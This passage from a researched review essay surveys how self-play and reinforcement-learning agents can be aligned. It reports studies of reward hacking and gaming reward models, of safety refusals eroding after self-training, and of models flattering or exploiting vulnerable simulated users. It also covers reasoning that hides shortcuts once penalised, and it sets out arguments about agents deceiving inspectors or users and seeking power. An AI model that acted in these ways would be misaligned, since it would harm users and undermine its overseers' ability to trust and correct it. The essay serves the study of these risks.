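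In some experiments with one reward model, the Solver learned to score well by answering most requests in Python, whether or not anyone would want code. The game was a fair contest, but neither player gained by correcting a flaw in the scoring. In response, Kuba and colleagues had the original model grade each exchange on seven points, including whether the user would probably like the style of the answer. They also penalised the players for moving too far from the original model, much as Diplodocus was penalised for departing from human play in Diplomacy. Without this penalty, the Challenger could start producing meaningless strings that confused the Solver.

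The experiment started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions. After self-play, a GPT-4o judge preferred the model to its original version in 40.6% of comparisons. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of existing requests reached 40.9%. Ties counted separately, so the original model would win only a third of comparisons with itself. The self-play used no human requests, but human judgement still influenced the model through the instruction training, the reward model and the seven grading points.

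EasyRL (Yu et al., 2026) trains models on their own selected answers to mathematics problems. A seven-billion-parameter model's score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, but further rounds added little or lowered it. Yu's team suspects that mistakes accumulated in the answers. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites another explanation for plateaus in long self-play runs, which is that the part of the system that writes the problems learns to game its reward.

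In mathematics, an outside check can expose such mistakes. A mistaken idea of what people want is harder to correct this way, because the model's own answers contain no new information about people. If training rewards whichever answer the model gives most often, it will strengthen errors the model makes consistently.

### Safety before and after self-play

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested four of the Absolute Zero models before and after training. Three of the tests measure the percentage of safe responses to harmful requests. The fourth, RedCode-Gen, measures the percentage of 160 requests for malicious code that the model refuses. Shao's team gave it only to the two coding models.

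| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| General, 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Coding, 7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coding, 14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All fourteen safety scores fell. HarmBench has only 400 requests, so a drop of four or five points could be partly due to chance. SALAD-Bench has more than 21,000, so chance in the choice of requests can't explain its drops of six to nine points. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training of two models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

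The models had not gone through the usual training to become assistants, so any caution they showed at the start came from pretraining or from being unable to do what was asked. A clumsy attempt to comply may count as a safe response, so some of the decline in safe responses could reflect greater skill. But greater skill doesn't explain why the smaller coding model went from refusing about 50 of the 160 requests for malicious code to refusing one.

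Nothing in Absolute Zero rewards harm, and its instructions exclude some dangerous software packages. But the exercises reward the model for always producing code or an answer, and they never include a request it should decline. As with Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner, the habit of declining may have disappeared because training continued without anything to maintain it. The before-and-after comparison doesn't show whether self-play weakens this habit more than the same amount of training on exercises written by people.

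Models that were more cautious to begin with also became less cautious. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families at first refused 96–99% of harmful requests. Under two methods of self-training, their refusal rates dropped by 15–20 percentage points within 200 steps and settled at around 70–75% by step 500. The paper predicts that longer training would do further damage, though the levelling off gives some reason to doubt this.

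Shao's team also tested SEAgent, which operates a computer and chooses its own practice tasks based on its recent failures. Before self-training, it avoided phishing websites and refused some harmful instructions. Afterwards it did neither. The share of risky tasks in which it completed something unsafe rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Part of that rise may come from the agent getting better at completing tasks of any kind, but the loss of refusals is also a change in behaviour.

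A model can become less cautious even if its parameters never change. Shao and colleagues had a much larger coding agent, with 480 billion parameters, write down strategies from its past work and read them before new tasks. Its refusal rate for malicious coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling it to treat the notes only as a reference raised the rate to 66.9%. For the general-purpose Absolute Zero model with seven billion parameters, a short round of safety training after self-play raised the HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%.

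### When the reward itself favours harm

In the Absolute Zero experiments, harm was a side effect. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, studied what happens when harmful behaviour can earn reward. They used reinforcement learning, but not self-play, to train 11 assistant models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to please simulated users. Half of the users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to flattery or to encouragement of something bad for them. A model could also please them in harmless ways, such as by asking about their situation.

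Eshuijs and colleagues measured how much more harmfully a model treated gameable users than other users. The table shows how this gap correlated with the model's size and with its scores on two safety tests taken before training. A positive number means the gap tended to be wider in larger models, or in models with safer scores.

| Environment | Harmful behaviour | Model size | Sycophancy test | MACHIAVELLI |
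|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | Encouraging a user's existing harmful habit | −0.84 | +0.31 | +0.13 |
| Action Advice | Encouraging a harmful act the user is considering | +0.81 | −0.87 | −0.05 |
| Political questions | Echoing the user's politics | +0.72 | −0.57 | −0.28 |

Larger models were safer in Therapy Talk and more harmful in the other two environments. In Therapy Talk, the prompt said that the model was a therapist and described gameable users as vulnerable. In Action Advice, the model was only a friendly chatbot and had to recognise gameable users from the way they wrote. When the researchers presented Action Advice as therapy, larger models were no longer more harmful. The pattern came close to that of Therapy Talk only after the researchers also described the users as vulnerable and removed the differences in writing style. Larger models were apparently better at noticing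 both warnings and users who wanted approval.

Existing safety benchmarks did little to predict harmful exploitation. Five of the seven, including MACHIAVELLI, had no statistically significant relation to it in any environment. The sycophancy test, which measures how readily a model adopts a user's stated opinion, strongly predicted exploitation only in the Action Advice environment. A discrimination test was related to exploitation in two environments, but in opposite directions.

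The experiment also separates the effects of pretraining from those of later training. Two seven-billion-parameter base models became about as exploitative in Therapy Talk as the smallest assistants, while assistants of the same size as the base models showed little or no exploitation. The base models had been trained on the same sort of text about therapists and vulnerable people, so preventing exploitation took safety training as well as knowledge.

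Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the protection to the fact that a model in this kind of training learns only from its own responses. Each model gave five responses to each of 600 prompts, and about 1,500 of these responses went to gameable users. If each of those 1,500 had a 5% chance of being harmful, about 75 would be, and training could reinforce the ones that scored well. If the chance were one in 1,000, only one or two would be harmful. (Both probabilities are invented for illustration.) A model that starts with decent habits is therefore much less likely to discover that harmful responses can score well. An agent trained from scratch lacks this protection because it starts by behaving randomly, which includes every harmful action available to it.

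But the protection can fail without warning. Three of the Qwen models, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed no exploitation at first, yet the 4-billion-parameter model ended up exploiting gameable users more than models a fraction of its size did. And the protection works only against learning new harms. Absolute Zero's models also learned from their own responses, and they still lost much of their tendency to refuse.

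Self-play can also train caution directly if the game is about safety. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) describes a model that plays both attacker and defender and keeps practising against attacks that once worked. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) uses three roles for a similar purpose, though it notes that balancing safety and usefulness remains difficult. In these systems, refusing harmful requests earns part of the reward, whereas in Absolute Zero it earned nothing.

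### Does the reasoning stay readable?

A language model's written reasoning can let people notice a bad aim before the model acts on it. But a reward for the final answer doesn't require the reasoning to be readable. For a model working alone, English resembles an arbitrary convention, since many other codes are possible. The model uses English, which people can read, because it began with English in pretraining.

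Absolute Zero's models kept most of it. They worked through programs line by line, tried out inputs and corrected themselves, and often wrote short plans as comments in their code. Zhao and colleagues also show a model switching to Chinese in the middle of an English solution. Someone who reads both languages can still follow it, and the reward didn't depend on the language.

Reasoning can also stay readable while becoming less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by its reasoning alone would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of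 why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Scoring the reasoning itself carries a different risk. If training penalised a model for writing that it was taking a shortcut, the model could avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it. The written reasoning might look the same in both cases.

### The two kinds of system, channel by channel

| Channel | Agent trained from scratch by self-play | Pretrained language model |
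|---|---|---|
| Human text | None | Supplies knowledge of what people value, along with many bad examples |
| Starting behaviour | Random | Imitation of human writers, usually followed by training as an assistant |
| Rules and environment | People write the whole simulated world | People write the checks, such as running code; conversation has few fixed rules |
| Reward | The main route for objectives; whatever it omits carries no weight | Changes habits the model already has, and can erode those it doesn't reward |
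| Curriculum | People or programs choose the levels, which affects which goal the agent learns | The model can write its own tasks, but their subjects reflect its pretraining |
| Conventions | Matches people's arbitrary choices only by luck, unless it gets some human data | Knows many conventions from text |
| Instructions | Only through a channel that designers build, such as XLand's formulas | Ordinary language |
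| Selection | Tests of strength can miss both weaknesses and bad manners | Most safety tests failed to predict which models would learn to exploit users |
| Evidence of its reasons | Moves, predictions and estimated values | Written reasoning, which people can read but which may not explain the answer |

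## Which alignment methods still work without human demonstrations?

People can judge what an agent does even if it was trained from scratch, understands no words and has no demonstrations to copy. For example, someone who can't do a backflip can still recognise when a simulated robot does a good one, even if the robot began by moving at random.

### Teaching by comparison

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) turned such judgements into a reward. A person watches two one- or two-second clips of the agent and says which is better or that they are equally good. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to assign rewards that fit these answers. Meanwhile, the agent trains on the predicted rewards and produces new clips for the person to compare.

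The method assumes that the answers depend on the rewards in this way:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(*R*(A)) / [exp(*R*(A)) + exp(*R*(B))]

*R*(A) is the total predicted reward over clip A. If the two clips have equal totals, the person should choose A half the time. If A's total is higher by 1, the person should choose it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the person's answers as probable as possible. The team also allowed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

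In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated one-legged robot learned from 900 human comparisons to do backflips and land upright. The comparisons took less than an hour, during which the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip.

Each comparison conveys at most about one bit, so the person supplied up to about 900 bits. Picking the best of 1,000 finished agents conveys only about ten. Comparisons can therefore convey much more information than selection, and they can steer training while the agent's habits are still forming.

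Christiano and colleagues also used tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent. With 700 human comparisons, simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more mixed. The team had to change the environments so that the comparisons were the agent's only guidance. Many environments originally ended an episode when the robot fell over, for example, which would have given the agent some information about what people want.

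A reward that depends only on the present moment can't express everything a judge cares about. *Preference Transformer* (2023) taught the same kind of robot a double backflip from 300 comparisons, using a reward model that takes earlier moments into account. A reward model without this memory failed because it couldn't count rotations. With memory, comparisons could in principle teach norms that depend on the past, such as keeping a promise, which XLand's formulas could not express. The judge would have to see both the promise and whether it was kept.

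The method typically fails in two ways. First, the comparisons may teach the reward model only part of the task. When Christiano's team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. Second, the person comparing the clips may misjudge what the agent did. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the image that made depth easier to see.

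### What a reward model misses

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes reward modeling as a general route to alignment. One network learns what to achieve, and another learns how to achieve it. The plan assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce it. The second assumption makes demonstrations unnecessary. For example, a weak chess player can't show AlphaZero how to play, but could say which of two games was more enjoyable.

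Leike and colleagues list five obstacles: the amount of feedback needed, situations unlike those the feedback covered, loopholes in the reward model, outcomes too harmful to risk even once, and agents that fail to learn the rewarded behaviour even when the reward is correct. They suggest that an agent with broad experience may need less feedback, because it may already have concepts such as fairness and cooperation that people would only need to point to. An agent trained by self-play in a narrow world may have few such concepts. It may also generalise from the feedback in ways that a person would not.

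The main concern *Deep Reinforcement Learning* raises about learned reward models is that agents can exploit their loopholes. It reproduces an experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The agent's predicted reward rose while its actual game score collapsed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton later studied this effect systematically. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* summarises their work, they found that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower performance as measured by a more reliable standard.

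In these cases, someone who tracked the true score would notice the problem. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure that such a person could miss. The researchers trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with rewards from Robometer, a model that judges success from camera images and needs no new human judgements for each task. Before training, the arm opened the right drawer in 17.2% of trials and only the wrong one in 14.1%. The table shows the change after training, in percentage points.

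| Source of the reward | Right drawer | Wrong drawer only |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| The simulator's own record of success | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer, with images altered to hide the wrong drawer's movement | +14.1 | +1.9 |

The arm succeeded more often, but Robometer could barely tell the right drawer from the wrong one. It scored 0.54 at this, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It had passed the usual accuracy test, scoring 0.85 at telling successes from failures, but most of those failures were attempts in which the arm achieved little, and these are easy to recognise.

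A short calculation shows why both outcomes grew. When training penalises an agent for moving away from its original behaviour, the best policy follows the rule

new frequency ∝ old frequency × exp(score/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that β is 1 and that the right drawer scores 1, the wrong drawer 0.9 and everything else 0. (These values are invented.) Starting from the frequencies above, the right drawer rises from 17% to 31% of trials and the wrong drawer from 14% to 23%. The wrong drawer gains although it scores less than the right one, because it mostly replaces attempts that score nothing.

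Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to predict, before training, which of three arrangements in a block-stacking task would go wrong. In the predicted arrangement, the robot went from stacking the wrong block in 20% of trials to 69%, while its error rate didn't rise in the other two. The drawer result also carried over to a physical robot arm, which opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before training with Robometer and 24.2% after. All these policies began with supervised training, so the exact figures don't apply to an agent that starts at random, but the formula holds regardless of where the original behaviour came from.

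### Treating the written reward as evidence

A hand-written reward is also a kind of human judgement. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a designer chose the reward because it produces good behaviour in the worlds the designer had in mind. Under that assumption, the reward is strong evidence of what the designer wants in those worlds, but weak evidence of what the designer wants when an agent meets something those worlds lacked.

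In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training maps contain only those kinds of ground, so it doesn't occur to her to mention lava, which the robot later meets. The true reward is a weighted sum of how many squares of each kind the robot crosses. After seeing Alice's written weights *w̃*, the robot's belief in some other set of weights *w* is

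P(*w* | *w̃*) ∝ P(*w*) · exp(β *w* · φ̃) / *Z*(*w*)

Here P(*w*) is the robot's prior belief, and φ̃ is the average count of each kind of square when the robot follows Alice's reward on the training maps. β is now how good the robot assumes Alice is at writing rewards, and *Z*(*w*) accounts for how well other rewards she could have written would have done on the same maps. No route on those maps crosses lava, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero and Alice's reward doesn't change the robot's belief about lava.

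To see what the robot should do next, suppose each step subtracts 1 from its reward, and a square of lava adds −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability. These numbers are again invented. The straight route takes ten steps, two of them on lava, and the route around the lava takes 14.

| Route | Lava is bad | Lava is neutral | Lava is good | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | −30 | −10 | +10 | −10 | −30 |
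| Around | −14 | −14 | −14 | −14 | −14 |

A robot that takes Alice's reward literally treats lava as neutral and drives straight across it. A robot that is uncertain about what Alice wants but maximises its average reward does the same, so uncertainty alone doesn't help. Only a robot that plans for the worst case goes around the lava, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed theirs to plan this way.

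On small simulated maps, this robot reliably avoided lava when it could observe the type of ground directly. In a harder version, it saw only 50 numbers for each square and had no category for lava. It still avoided lava when Alice based her reward on those raw numbers, but did worse when she based it on the output of a program that sorted squares into grass, dirt and target.

The table also shows a drawback of this caution, since the robot would have gone around the unfamiliar squares even if they had held gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot ask the designer in such cases. The method also needs a list of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one. In a follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method combines these as evidence about the true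 reward.

Inverse reward design protects against omissions in the reward a designer writes, but not against an agent learning the wrong goal. The robot in these experiments plans its route using an explicit reward, so it can treat that reward as uncertain. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin acted from a trained policy without consulting a reward.

### An assistant that doesn't know the goal

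Uncertainty is more useful when the agent can learn from the person as it works. In an assistance game, a human and an assistant share a reward that only the human knows. The assistant does best by working out what the human wants, and gains nothing from fooling the human into approving of its behavior.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) adapted AlphaZero to an assistance game in a world based on Minecraft, where the assistant helps a person build one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses without having seen it. AlphaZero can search ahead because it knows the rules and what counts as winning. The assistant doesn't know the goal or what the person will do next, so its network learns to predict both, and it uses those predictions to search.

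With a simulated human, the assistant built about a quarter of the house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained mainly by imitation. When a person broke one block of a wall that was too tall, the assistant often inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

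Building a good simulated human still took demonstrations. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried simulated builders that had learned purely from reward, including one trained with AlphaZero's method. These finished houses much faster than people do and predicted people's actions badly. The most useful simulated human combined search with imitation of play recorded in 18 sessions with five people. The assistant learned by trial and error, but like the cooking and driving agents, it needed a little data about the kind of partner it would serve.

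*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a philosophical objection to assistance games. The assistant is uncertain about which utility function a person has, but it always assumes that the person has one. If some values can't be measured on a common scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, the function it is trying to learn doesn't exist. This would matter for an agent that had to weigh honesty against kindness, but not for one in a house-building game, where the goal is a definite arrangement of blocks.

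### Rewards that language models write

Designers can also have a language model write the reward function. Eureka, a 2023 system, does this over several rounds. After each round, it gives the model statistics about the best candidate, such as how much reward each term contributed, and the model writes improved versions. In one case, Eureka taught a humanoid to throw a package it should have pushed.

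This works well for short tasks. On 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm, policies trained with Eureka's rewards succeeded 87% of the time, versus 74% for detailed rewards written by people. The 2026 successor by Lee and colleagues reached 90%.

The successor's video check can catch faults that don't show up in the numbers. In one run of the package task, the humanoid pushed the box to the target by leaning on it with its torso. The numbers showed complete success, but the instruction had called for pushing with both hands. The model that reviewed the videos detected the weak hand contact and rewrote the code so that moving the box forward earned no reward unless both hands touched it. Over several rounds, the score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 out of 1. In a test that added the system's components one at a time, the video check accounted for most of the improvement over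 Eureka.

The system trains up to eight policies in each of five rounds, which takes a lot of compute. It also works poorly when one step of a task interferes with the next. In a basketball task, rewards for catching the ball discouraged the robot from learning to throw it.

A language model may be better at identifying what matters than at deciding how much each thing matters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that models given detailed instructions still wrote poorly aligned rewards, so their method uses models to choose what to measure and learns the weights from comparisons between outcomes. In their pandemic example, two language models discuss the task and agree on quantities to measure, such as the number of critical cases and the strictness of a lockdown. The system then invents outcomes and asks which is better, for example fewer critical cases under a strict lockdown or more under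 a lenient one. The resulting rewards came much closer to the intended ones than rewards the model wrote directly. However, the answers came from a known formula or another language model, so the method has not yet been shown to work with people.

With either approach, the reward comes from a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing, even though the agent's own network can start from random parameters and never process any text. This efficiently brings in human judgements about packages and pandemics, but also the model's misunderstandings.

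### Worlds that favour obedience

The methods so far require someone to judge which behaviour is good. In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that this may not be possible for agents that become intelligent by competing in large simulated worlds. Agents rewarded for gathering simulated food may learn to form coalitions or invent ways to communicate, and it isn't clear which behaviour in such a world a judge should approve of. The important outcome is the motives they learn there. For example, an agent that learned to hoard resources could later behave well as the head of a company only because it was waiting for more power.

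Regret-maximising curricula and reward terms based on moral theories both act on an agent's motives during training. Ngo proposed making obedience the motive by placing human instructors in the simulated world and attaching large rewards to following their instructions. The instructions should often conflict with what the agents already want, so that no other motive earns the reward as reliably. Moving the coin in CoinRun worked for the same reason.

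A second proposal uses two agents that share a reward. The planner receives detailed instructions for a task too complicated to do alone, and the worker receives only short commands from the planner. The instructions change partway through each task, so the worker has to keep listening. Each worker also trains with many planners so that it doesn't learn the habits of just one. Ngo added broader conditions that might favour obedience: agents with specialised abilities, knowledge that agents can get only from one another, and tasks that require large groups to coordinate.

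Evan Hubinger's survey of proposals for safe advanced AI, from the same year, included a similar plan. Designers would train agents in a world where cooperation, honesty and following human instructions benefit the agents, and then inspect the trained networks before using them. Hubinger thought it very hard to predict which behaviour would ultimately succeed in such a complex world. Agents might follow instructions only because doing so helps them gain power. He thought inspection could plausibly catch an agent that had learned a substitute goal, but probably not one that was trying to deceive the inspectors.

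Ngo worried that agents might learn to obey other artificial agents but not people, who are very different from them. He described his comparisons with human evolution as aids to intuition, not as plausible routes to safe AI. He also expected that it would be easier to make agents cooperate by rewarding them directly for one another's success.

One commenter objected that an agent which already wants to survive and gather resources would simply learn that obedience serves those goals. Ngo hoped that starting obedience training early, before other motives had become fixed, would help. He also noted that designers can choose instructions that directly oppose those motives, which they can't easily do when training an agent to run a company. Another commenter suggested that agents might obey only instructions in the exact format used in training, since they would benefit from ignoring other agents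 who imitated the instructors.

Ngo offered arguments but no experiments, and the evidence from other work is mixed. XLand's agents switched goals when their formula changed partway through a game, so training can produce an agent that keeps acting on the latest instruction. But they also tended to dominate weaker players, which supports the worry that obedience wouldn't extend to people. The learner that was rewarded by a simulated caregiver for helping stopped helping once the reward was gone, as the first commenter would have predicted.

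### Looking inside the network

Hubinger's plan depends on people being able to tell what a network has learned. The best-studied case is AlphaZero. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) used a very simple formula to try to predict ideas that people use in chess, such as the balance of material or a threat of checkmate, from the network's internal activity. This worked for many of the ideas, and worked better as training went on. People supplied the list of ideas to look for. A successful prediction shows that the network contains the information, but not that it uses it to choose moves.

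In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for chess ideas that people don't already have. They searched for patterns of activity in AlphaZero that distinguish its preferred lines of play from worse ones, and kept those that another network could learn from examples and that seldom appear in human games. Four grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these patterns and then found AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions. The sample is small, but the result suggests that people can learn some of what agents discover through self-play.

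These are ideas about how to win, and AlphaZero's goal was already known. The maze agents that learned to run to the corner are a better test of whether researchers can find an agent's goal inside its network. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of these agents and found 11 channels, or grids of numbers inside the network, that track where the cheese is. Changing these numbers often sent the agent to a different place. The researchers could also make it largely ignore the cheese. They concluded that the agent had several goals and that the layout of the maze affected which one it pursued.

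Researchers have read agents' plans as well as their targets. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban with no built-in search. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can easily get one stuck. The researchers could predict from the agent's internal activity, square by square, which way it would later push the boxes. When they changed that activity, the agent often carried out a different plan.

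Researchers can sometimes read and redirect an agent's goal, provided it is a place in a small maze or a route for a box. In both cases they knew what to look for and could check their reading against the agent's next actions. Nobody has located anything like consideration for others in a network trained by self-play. A goal the agent was hiding would be even harder to find, because its behaviour wouldn't confirm the reading.

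### Letting copies argue before a judge

Judging behaviour also gets harder as agents become more capable. Leike and colleagues propose training agents on simpler tasks, then using them to help people evaluate harder ones. For instance, a person judging an agent that writes novels could rely on assistants that summarise the plot and check the grammar. Leike and colleagues leave open whether small mistakes by the assistants would grow from one stage to the next.

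*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training an agent through self-play, with two copies taking turns arguing about a question until a human judge picks a winner. As in chess, one copy's win is the other's loss, but the judge determines who has won, so the judge's habits of mind are part of the rules. Letting pawns move sideways lowered the value of AlphaZero's queen, and a judge who is easily impressed by confidence would likewise raise the value of sounding confident.

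Debate depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. If they are, each debater's best strategy is to tell the truth, and the judge can settle questions that would be too hard to check alone. An answer has to withstand every objection that an equally capable opponent can find, as well as the judge's own inspection, and the judge needs to follow only the one line of argument the debaters choose.

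Irving and colleagues tested debate with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple program that saw only a few pixels of each picture. Given six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters, one honest and one lying, took turns revealing the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. The debaters chose their pixels by tree search and had learned nothing from people.

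Khan and colleagues (2024) later had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) then trained the debaters by self-play, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. As the debaters became better at winning, the judge's accuracy rose by about four percentage points. Training models to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no such improvement, which suggests that the opponent kept the arguments honest.

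The judge in that last experiment was a language model, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would judge debaters trained to exploit human weaknesses. KataGo's ratings rose for years while a flaw that none of its copies could exploit went unnoticed. Two copies of a debater could likewise miss the same error, and then neither would point it out to the judge.

An agent trained from scratch could take part in only some of these debates. It could learn to reveal pixels or point out squares on a chessboard. But to argue about whether somebody had broken a promise, it would need a human language, which it would have to learn from people.

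## Could a general agent trained from scratch be given good values?

A debating agent could learn a language from people, but some investors are betting that a machine could learn without people altogether. In January, Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, had left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. In April the London company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion. Its law firm, Cooley, calls this Europe's largest ever seed financing in *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), and says the company aims to build a "superlearner that discovers all knowledge from its own experience". In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written for Sequoia Capital, one of the two lead investors, Huang and Lin describe an agent that learns "in a world built to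 teach it", with no pretraining and no imitation.

In June the company named Google Cloud as its infrastructure partner, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September the company hired six senior people and gave them the title of cofounder. Two of them, Junhyuk Oh and Wojciech Czarnecki, had worked on the Disco57 learning rule and the capture-the-flag agents. None of these announcements reports a trained agent.

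If the plan worked, it would produce a very capable agent that had never learned from human writing. Its values would have to come from its rewards, its simulated worlds and the choices of the people training it.

### Rewards taken from the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, had already sketched how such an agent might get its goals. They argue that AI is running out of human data that could improve a strong system, and that agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their actions. Their proposal is less strict than Ineffable's because it allows some human data. One of their examples, the theorem-proving program AlphaProof, started from about 100,000 human proofs and then generated a hundred million more.

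Silver and Sutton object to a common way of using human feedback, in which an expert rates an agent's answer before anyone has tried it. An agent trained like this can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton prefer what they call grounded rewards, which measure what happens when an answer is tried. An expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, for example, but a grounded reward would come from someone who had eaten the cake. Other grounded rewards might use exam results, a patient's resting heart rate or the level of carbon dioxide in the air.

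An agent that pursued one such measurement forever would make a poor assistant. They therefore suggest a second neural network that chooses the reward. It takes in the agent's dealings with the user and with the world, and returns a number. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user then reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network. Silver and Sutton describe two levels of optimisation without giving formulas, but the idea can be written as

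π(*w*) = argmax over π of E[Σ γᵗ*r*(*w*, *s*ₜ)]

*w*\* = argmax over *w* of E[*F*(π(*w*))]

where *w* stands for the settings of the reward network, *s*ₜ for what happens at step *t*, and *F* for the user's feedback. The agent optimises the first line and the adjustment process optimises the second. Singh, Lewis and Barto searched for rewards in the same way, with fitness where the user's feedback is here. But they could run an agent's whole life again with a different reward, whereas a user's assistant has only one life to learn from, and it acts in the real world while the search goes on.

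Silver and Sutton's main safety claim is that people can correct a bad reward gradually. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example, a machine told to make paperclips uses up the Earth to do it. Silver and Sutton reply that signs of human concern could change the reward long before that. They point out that people already set goals for one another and revise them when somebody games them. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that agents acting alone for long periods would give people fewer chances to step in.

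Two other suggested benefits are weaker. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it was causing distress and change its behaviour, but it would have a reason to change only if distress already lowered its reward. Physical experiments take time, which may slow an AI that is improving itself. That leaves time for correction in drug development, where trials take years, but much less in programming.

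Silver and Sutton also regard human data as a source of mistakes. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and only contact with the world could have corrected it. Training without human data might also remove some bad moral habits, because the agent would have no swindlers to imitate. But the sumo wrestlers learned to feint without human examples, because feinting won matches. A false belief about physics leads to failed predictions, which an agent can learn from, but cruelty doesn't make predictions fail. An agent will therefore learn from experience to avoid cruelty only if cruelty lowers its reward.

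### Why Byrnes thinks the plan fails

Steven Byrnes, who works full time on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, published a long reply to Silver and Sutton in 2025. Like them, he expects agents that learn from experience to eventually surpass people, but he disagrees with them about the rewards. His argument has several premises, which readers can accept or reject separately.

Byrnes argues that a capable agent could raise any of the proposed measurements in ways nobody wants. In the extreme case, an agent rewarded for a user's heart rate and step count does best by forcing the user to exercise under threat. Adding a penalty for signs of distress gives the agent a reason to hide or suppress those signs. If the reward includes the user's own reports, the agent can gain by deceiving the user or controlling how the reports are made. Byrnes pictures the second network as setting weights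 for perhaps a hundred measurements. If every possible set of weights is dangerous, a better method of choosing among them doesn't help.

The argument depends mostly on this premise, and Byrnes admits that he may have misread a vague proposal. A network that takes in everything the user says and does could express much more than a hundred weights can, so some setting of it might be a good reward, but training on user feedback would still have to reach that setting. Users can only rate what they notice, and the robot hand earned good ratings just by seeming to grasp an object from the camera's angle. So the claim that every available reward is bad is unproven, but nobody has given a reason to expect that user satisfaction would lead to a good one.

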